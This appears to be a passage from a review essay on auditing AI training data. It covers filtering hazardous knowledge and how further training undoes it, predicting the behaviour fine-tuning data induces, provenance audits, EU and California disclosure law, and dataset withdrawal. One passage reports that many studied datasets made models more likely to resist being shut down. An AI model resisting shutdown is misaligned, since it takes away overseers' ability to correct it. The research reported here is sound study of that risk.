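Removing toxic text can make a model harder to control, while removing biology or medicine reliably makes it ignorant of those subjects. These results seem to contradict each other, but *Deep Ignorance* suggests that they differ because of what the model has to learn. Knowledge consists of precise facts that appear in a small part of the data, and a model that never encounters them can't easily work them out. Toxicity is a tendency that requires no rare facts. A model can learn to be rude from ordinary arguments and can combine common words into an insult that appears nowhere in its data.

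The researchers offered this as a hypothesis, but they had some evidence. They tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. Those models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data.

Rathi and Radford found a related difference when they taught their models to refuse medical questions. The models trained without medical tokens could still learn to recognise these questions. After the same refusal training, they refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The models trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

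Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only has to detect that a question contains words it was never trained on. Detecting unfamiliar words doesn't work for toxicity because the words in an insult also appear in harmless sentences, so the model has to identify how someone is using them. They tested this explanation by checking whether the filtered models could distinguish papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease. The filtered models were worse at this than unfiltered ones, although the larger filtered models could distinguish medicine from other subjects almost as well as unfiltered models could.

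An auditor should interpret a count differently when assessing a model's knowledge than when assessing its behavior. If a dataset contains no text on a narrow technical subject, a model trained on it will probably know little about that subject unless someone supplies the information later. A model trained on data with little hate speech will probably produce less of it before further training, but the count doesn't establish how the finished product will behave.

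Even when the target is precise knowledge, someone must specify what counts as harmful. *Deep Ignorance* took most of its specification from an existing set of test questions, and the researchers deliberately removed too much data so that they would miss little harmful material. They acknowledge that they did not try to draw the line between dangerous and legitimate biology.

### Whether the effects last

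Developers usually train a model further after pretraining, so an effect of the pretraining data matters more if it survives that later training. Longpre and colleagues found that models did worse on news, tweets and papers from years far from the date of their pretraining data, even after fine-tuning on examples from the same year as the test text. Scores fell by about 0.4 points on average for each year of difference. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the effect of 4chan text also survived DPO, but it reversed, and the model pretrained on more toxic data became the less toxic one.

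Knowledge filtered out of pretraining data can stay out of the model if later training is on other subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models trained further on Wikipedia text did not learn the missing biology. The same training quickly undid a safeguard added to an unfiltered model after pretraining. The filtered models also resisted 300 million tokens of training on the removed subject, more than ten times as much as the safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. The paper notes that 300 million tokens is still not much for someone with the right data and equipment.

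Later work on protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, was less encouraging. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed a sensitive category of proteins from the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Filtering reduced performance on the removed category, especially in larger models, and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. But further training on the removed material restored nearly all the lost performance. This took more computing power for larger models, but only a modest amount even for the largest.

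The two studies differ in their models, data and tests, so they don't establish how long the effects of filtering would last in a current large language model. Both suggest that the effects last only until someone who wants to reverse them has the right data. A developer can control who trains a model further only by keeping it on its own servers instead of publishing it.

Some researchers think developers should keep dangerous text and label it. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) continued pretraining existing models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text in which a special marker preceded each hazardous sentence. They then trained the models to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and refuse them when it was absent. The developer never supplies the marker to the public. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the method reduced accuracy on hazardous questions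 from 79.2 to 17.9 per cent, while average accuracy on general and biological knowledge fell from 79.7 to 74.2 per cent. Training the same model only to refuse reduced hazardous accuracy to 1.9 per cent, but average accuracy on general and biological knowledge fell to 47.9 per cent because the model refused too many harmless questions.

Lee and colleagues also varied how many of the hazardous answers in the training data were correct. They measured how selective the refusals were:

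selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate for harmless questions ÷ refusal rate for hazardous questions)

Across 24 training runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge were more selective, with a rank correlation of 0.54. This appears to conflict with Rathi and Radford's finding that having less knowledge made refusal easier, but their models only had to separate medicine from everything else. Lee and colleagues tested whether models could tell hazardous biology from ordinary virology, the kind of fine distinction that filtered models had difficulty making.

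Lee and colleagues did not train any models from scratch, so all their models started with knowledge that a pretraining filter might have removed. The model still contains the hazardous knowledge, so their method also assumes that outsiders can't obtain the model itself.

### Predicting behaviour before training

Retraining a large model to check each suspicious part of its data would take too much compute. Predicting the effect from the data alone would take far less. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to make such predictions for fine-tuning, using datasets that can change a model's preferences without mentioning them. For instance, a model may develop a preference for pandas after training on text that seems unrelated to them.

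They ran an existing model on each training example *i* and recorded its hidden state *h*ᵢ, the list of numbers that represents the example inside the model. They averaged these lists into a summary *h* of the whole dataset. Then, without any training, they asked the model questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and added the summary to its internal activity *a* as it answered:

*a*′ = *a* + *α* × *h*

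The number *α* controls the strength of the effect. If the altered model named pandas more often, the researchers predicted that a model trained on the dataset would too. The table gives the percentage of a 14-billion-parameter model's answers that named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
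| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The predictions for pandas and the UK were close. The one for Reagan was far too low, and the one for New York was in the wrong direction. All four predictions were increases, so always guessing an increase would have got the direction right just as often. Wang and colleagues also tried values of *α* from 0 to 8 and used the best result, which they could only do because they already knew the answer.

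Still, the method detected signs of these preferences in the data, while a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o found none. It took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning. It also roughly predicted a decline in safety. After training on harmless instructions unrelated to safety, the model gave unsafe answers to 44.9 per cent of test prompts, up from 40.8 per cent. The method had predicted 52.1 per cent.

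In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues tested whether people can make such predictions by reading the data. They showed 21 machine-learning researchers examples from 64 fine-tuning datasets and asked which of eight behaviours each dataset would cause. Many datasets caused more than one, so Ye and colleagues decided after the study to count any of those as a correct answer. Under that rule, random guesses would be right 50 per cent of the time. The participants were right in 63 per cent of 168 predictions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier language model, was right in 86 per cent.

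The model beat the researchers partly because one answer was so often correct. About 67 per cent of the datasets made a model more likely to resist being shut down, so anyone who always gave that answer would have beaten the researchers. When Ye and colleagues counted only the behaviour that each dataset was meant to cause, the model was right 57 per cent of the time and the researchers 21 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance. Larger language models were not consistently better at the task than smaller ones.

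The researchers also chose from a list of eight behaviours, which an auditor of a pretraining dataset would not have. However, Ye and colleagues included datasets whose effects were hard for other language models to predict, so ordinary data may be easier to judge.

All of this evidence about prediction comes from fine-tuning existing models on small datasets. Ye and colleagues' datasets had about 150 examples each, and Wang and colleagues' Reagan dataset had 8,747. In Wang and colleagues' preference tests, every example came from data built to produce the preference. They expect mixed data to be harder and left it for future work. Averaging over a web corpus would probably hide the signal, since a kind of text that makes up one document in 2,000 would contribute only a two-thousandth of the average. Before pretraining there is also no model to test, so an auditor would have to use one trained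 on other data and assume that the new model would respond the same way.

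## Disclosure, provenance and the law

An auditor who can't predict how a dataset will affect a model can still find out where the data came from, whether its owners allowed this use, and what the developer has told the public. These questions concern the dataset's provenance, the record of its origins and of what people have done to it since, and their answers don't depend on what models are later trained on it. The European Union and California now require developers to publish parts of this record.

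### Tracing 3,916 datasets to their sources

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who document AI datasets, carried out one of the largest provenance audits. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) covers 3,916 public datasets from 1990 to 2024 (3,717 text, 104 video and 95 speech). For each dataset, the researchers recorded the creators and their countries, the languages, the licence, the sources of the content and the terms attached to those sources. The text datasets are for training after pretraining, so the findings on text don't describe web corpora such as C4.

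The audit traced datasets back to their sources because a dataset's licence may permit uses that its creator has no right to permit. For example, a researcher may release video transcripts for any use although the website that hosts the videos forbids commercial use. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but more than 80 per cent of the content came from sources with non-commercial restrictions. The first figure is a share of datasets and the second is a share of content, so a few very large datasets could account for much of the gap. A developer who read only the licences would still miss most of the restrictions. These figures measure legal risk, not proven infringement, because a website's terms don't bind everyone and copyright law has exceptions.

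Since 2019, web crawls, social media (especially YouTube) and synthetic data have supplied more of this material than all other sources combined. This shift makes informed consent less likely, since volunteers who record sentences for a speech dataset at least know what the recordings are for.

Longpre and colleagues found that the number of languages and countries in the datasets they audited rose, but that there was no significant improvement since 2013 in how evenly the data represent them. Counting languages can therefore mislead. A new Yoruba dataset adds a language to the list, but Yoruba's share of the data can still fall if English grows faster. Organisations in Africa and South America created less than 0.2 per cent of the content in each medium. An auditor can establish these facts without a target task, but whether the shortage harms anyone depends on how the data are used, such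 as whether a company sells a speech recogniser in Lagos.

### How the law handles a missing task

Three legal rules on training data differ in how much they depend on a system's purpose.

| Rule | Covers | Main duty | Role of purpose | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | High-risk AI systems | Check data for bias, errors and gaps | Sets the standard for the checks | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
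| EU AI Act, Article 53 | General-purpose AI models | Publish a summary of training content | None in the summary | Since 2 August 2025; older models by 2 August 2027 |
| California's AB 2013 | Generative AI offered to Californians since 2022 | Publish a summary on 12 topics | Developers explain how the data serve it | Since 1 January 2026 |

Article 10 of the AI Act resembles the task-based audit. It requires makers of systems in sensitive areas, such as hiring and credit scoring, to look for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, all in view of the system's intended purpose. They must also suit the people and places the system is meant for. The current wording is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the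 AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act.

For a hiring tool, an auditor can use these requirements to determine which applicants to compare and which decision to check. But the tool's seller may have built it on another company's language model. The Act requires the model's maker to tell such sellers the type and provenance of the training data and how it was curated, but not to hand over the data. The seller can therefore examine its own records of past applicants much more thoroughly than the billions of web pages used to train the model. It is unclear how far Article 10 obliges anyone to examine those pages when the model is used for hiring.

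Article 53 avoids the difficulty by not requiring a judgement about the data's suitability. The maker of a general-purpose model must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The template has three parts:

1. General information identifies the model and its maker, and gives the kinds of data, their approximate size, their languages and the date of the latest additions.
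2. The list of sources covers public datasets, licensed and other private data, crawled websites, data from users, and synthetic data. Developers name the large public datasets. For crawled data, they also name their crawlers, give the collection period and list the top 10 per cent of web domains by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies.
3. The part on processing describes how the developer respected copyright holders' objections and what it did about illegal content.

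The size bands are wide. For text, the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so C4 and Dolma would fall in the same band although Dolma is about 19 times as large. The list of domains is more useful because an auditor could examine pages from the main websites, although the current pages may differ from those the developer collected.

Under the heading on illegal content, developers describe in general terms how they avoided or removed material that is illegal under EU law, for instance with blocklists, keywords or classifiers. They don't have to report how much they found, how often their detectors were wrong, or what they missed. Amazon could state that it had checked its data against lists of known abuse images without disclosing that it found 4,376 of them. The heading doesn't cover stereotypes or lawful insults.

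Makers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation that covers how they selected their data and any methods they used to detect bias. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, can request this documentation, but the public can't. Most open-source models are exempt from this duty but still need the public summary.

### The 2026 amendment and its enforcement

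The dates in the table reflect an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026. The amendment moved the duties for listed high-risk uses, which include hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). It also delayed the duties for AI in regulated products such as lifts by 12 months, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It did not defer the duties on general-purpose models (Steptoe, 2026). The less demanding rule, which only requires a summary, therefore applies years before the one that requires checks for bias.

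The AI Office gained full investigative and enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL (2026), Luxembourg's industry federation. It can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No fine over a training summary is publicly known.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the amendment, also removes one obstacle to auditing. Checking for bias often requires sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, whose use data protection law restricts. The AI Act had allowed makers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The regulation extends this permission to makers and users of other AI systems and models, but only where strictly necessary. A developer could now use it to check a pretraining dataset, but it gives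 no new right to independent researchers who neither make nor use the system.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned the sale of any system that foreseeably and repeatably produces child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, unless the system has reasonable safeguards. The regulation lists data cleaning, refusal training and output filters as examples of safeguards. The ban concerns what a system produces, so a developer could comply through other safeguards without changing the dataset.

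### California's question about purpose

AB 2013 requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists what the summary must cover. Developers must name the sources or owners of the data, describe the kinds and number of data points, and disclose any copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate consumer information. They must also state whether they bought or licensed the data, when they collected and first used them, how and why they cleaned them, and whether they used synthetic data.

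One disclosure topic, how the datasets further the intended purpose of the system, comes from task-based auditing. The developer of a tool that drafts radiology reports could answer that the tool learns the usual findings and phrasing from old reports. A reader could then ask which hospitals and patients the reports came from. The developer of a chatbot could answer that the text helps the model learn language, which would be true of almost any text.

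None of the 12 topics concerns hate speech, stereotypes or illegal images, though a developer might mention them when describing how it cleaned the data. The published summaries are also broad. OpenAI's summary groups the data behind all its systems, collected since around 2018, into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Readers can't tell from it which websites' data went into a particular model. Popular AI adds that an illustrator might learn where a developer obtained images, but the law doesn't require a searchable list of works.

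The law sets no penalties of its own. California would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Justice Department has requested money to do so. Elon Musk's xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. xAI argues that the law compels it to speak, is too vague and takes its trade secrets without compensation. In a court motion, xAI called the summaries "a roadmap" for competitors (quoted in Law360, *xAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*).

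California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, that they help people judge where a system's biases might come from, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November, and one of its judges asked the state's lawyer what would limit the power to demand information. The court had not published a decision by 28 November.

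The law meanwhile remains in force. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' concern that a broad ruling might also invalidate other disclosure laws. The state's argument is strongest for a summary detailed enough to be useful, but such a summary is also the most likely to contain a trade secret.

### Whether developers disclose more over time

Before these laws, developers decided for themselves what to publish. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, October 2026) tested whether later models come with better documentation than earlier ones. It examined 41 releases from 17 language model families. Of these, 27 were open-weight, meaning anyone can download the model but not necessarily its data, and 14 also came with substantial access to training code and data.

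The study scored each release on 24 yes-or-no criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that rates AI companies. The criteria cover topics such as how developers acquired and processed the data, what the data contain, and how much computing power the developers used. GPT-5.6 extracted evidence from technical reports and proposed the scores. One author checked every score against the sources, and the other then reviewed the result. Because the second check was not independent, they could not calculate how often two people would agree.

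The average score was 5.2 for the open-weight releases and 16.1 for the others. Part of this gap comes from the method, because access to code and data helped determine both the groups and the scores. Comparing releases within the same family is more informative. Across 24 pairs of successive releases, the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six releases, while Llama's fell from 10 to 6 and then rose to 8.

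This suggests that disclosure has not steadily improved, but it is weaker evidence that disclosure is declining. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would occur about a third of the time. The sample isn't random, and older releases have had longer to accumulate documentation. Islam and Zaman also gave no credit for an earlier description unless the developer stated that it still applied, so some apparent declines may reflect unchanged practices that developers didn't mention again.

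Totals can also hide changes that matter to an auditor. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two open models, both scored 17, but OLMo 3 gained three criteria and lost three others. Llama 1's report named its data sources, including C4, and gave each one's share of the training text, so an auditor could apply published findings about C4. Llama 3.1's report described the data processing in more detail than Llama 2's but gave no equivalent list of sources. Islam and Zaman recommend that developers specify with every release which earlier descriptions still apply, which have changed and where the evidence is.

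Developers documented how much data they had used far more often than what the data contained. Of the 41 releases, 37 met the criterion for data size, but only three met the criterion for subject matter and only two met the criterion for languages. None of the 14 releases that were more open met the language criterion, although outsiders with access to the data could count the languages themselves.

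### What a list of sources leaves out

A complete list of sources would still leave most questions about harm unanswered. A summary could describe both Common Crawl and C4 as crawled web text, yet Mendu and colleagues found that toxic sexual content was about four times as common in Common Crawl as in C4. The difference comes largely from filtering, which a developer can describe in a sentence without giving its results.

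Legally obtained content can still be harmful. LibriVox's recordings of out-of-copyright books carry unusually little legal risk, but Agnew and colleagues found many racist and anti-queer terms in them. Conversely, including a novelist's pirated book in a dataset may wrong the novelist without teaching a model anything that harms its users.

A summary may also be incomplete. In a copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used for training. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that a federal judge thought such a low number "seems rather fanciful". The judge only expressed doubt, but the plaintiffs could at least challenge Meta's account in court, whereas most readers of a training summary have no way to check whether it is complete.

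Disclosure still helps auditors decide where to look. If a summary names a forum known for abuse, auditors can sample the forum and test the model for the language they find there. They have almost nothing to test if the summary lists only "publicly available data".

### Audits confined to open datasets

Developers rarely disclose the datasets behind commercial products, so outside auditors mostly examine public ones and try to generalise from them. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, found this pattern in a review of 341 academic audits from 2018 to 2022. As a result, a developer who publishes a dataset gets more criticism than one who keeps a worse dataset secret. Findings about an open dataset may not apply to a closed one, because the filters, the licensed material and the amount of data from each source can differ.

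External auditors, as the review defines them, have no contract with the organisation they examine. They can choose their own questions, but they struggle to get information and have little legal protection if a company retaliates. Auditors hired by a company usually get better access, but the company selects and pays them, and their reports may stay confidential.

Even an audit with clear findings may change nothing. Birhane and colleagues found that the effects of dataset audits were often unclear, apart from a few prominent cases such as the withdrawal of TinyImages. They attribute this partly to academic habits, since researchers often aim to publish and rarely demand a specific change. The word "accountability" appeared in 9 per cent of the abstracts of dataset audits, compared with a third of the abstracts of studies of a whole setting, such as child welfare services, though there were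 only 15 such studies. Word counts are a crude measure of what researchers want, and a study's effects may take years to appear.

Campaigners outside universities had clearer successes. The legal group Foxglove helped overturn the exam grades that an algorithm had given British students. Everyone knew what the algorithm was for, the students could see how it had harmed them, and a public body could cancel the decision. An auditor who finds stereotypes in a web corpus usually has none of these advantages. Illegal content is an exception, and LAION withdrew LAION-5B because of it the year after the reviewed period ended.

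### Withdrawing a dataset properly

When an audit finds that a dataset should no longer be used, its creators need a way to end that use. Luccioni and colleagues studied six datasets that their creators had withdrawn in whole or part. Three disappeared from their websites with no explanation there. One of these was Duke University's collection of surveillance footage, though its lead creator apologised in the student newspaper. Only the creators of TinyImages asked people to delete their copies, and CIFAR-10, a popular dataset derived from TinyImages, still remained in use.

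They propose that creators publish a report with six parts:

1. The reasons for withdrawal, including who is at risk.
2. A plan for ending access, informing users and identifying derived datasets.
3. A way to appeal against the decision.
4. A timetable that takes account of how urgent the harm is.
5. Rules for later access, since researchers and courts may still need the data.
6. A check by scientific conferences that new papers don't use withdrawn datasets.

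Luccioni and colleagues want each dataset to have a permanent identifier, and a central public directory where researchers can look up its status. They also want creators to keep reviewing their datasets as laws and language change, and to withdraw a dataset carefully if they no longer have the money or staff to maintain it. They accept that a creator who fears a lawsuit may be unable to give every legal reason for a withdrawal.

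The proposal suits a dataset with a known group of users. In its worked example, an imaginary laboratory can email everyone who downloaded its pictures of faces because it recorded their addresses. The proposal is harder to apply to CommonPool, which users had downloaded more than 2 million times. Common Crawl is more difficult still, because C4, FineWeb and many other datasets contain copies of its pages, and deleting a page from the archive would not delete those copies. A directory would help careful developers find out about a withdrawal, but it could not make anyone stop using the data.

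Withdrawing a dataset also leaves models already trained on it unchanged. Regulators can sometimes require companies to delete models as well as data. In a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, the photo-storage company Ever had to delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts, and the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos. Ever held both the photos and the models, whereas the creators of a public web dataset control only their own copy of it, and no one has a full list of the models other people have trained on it.
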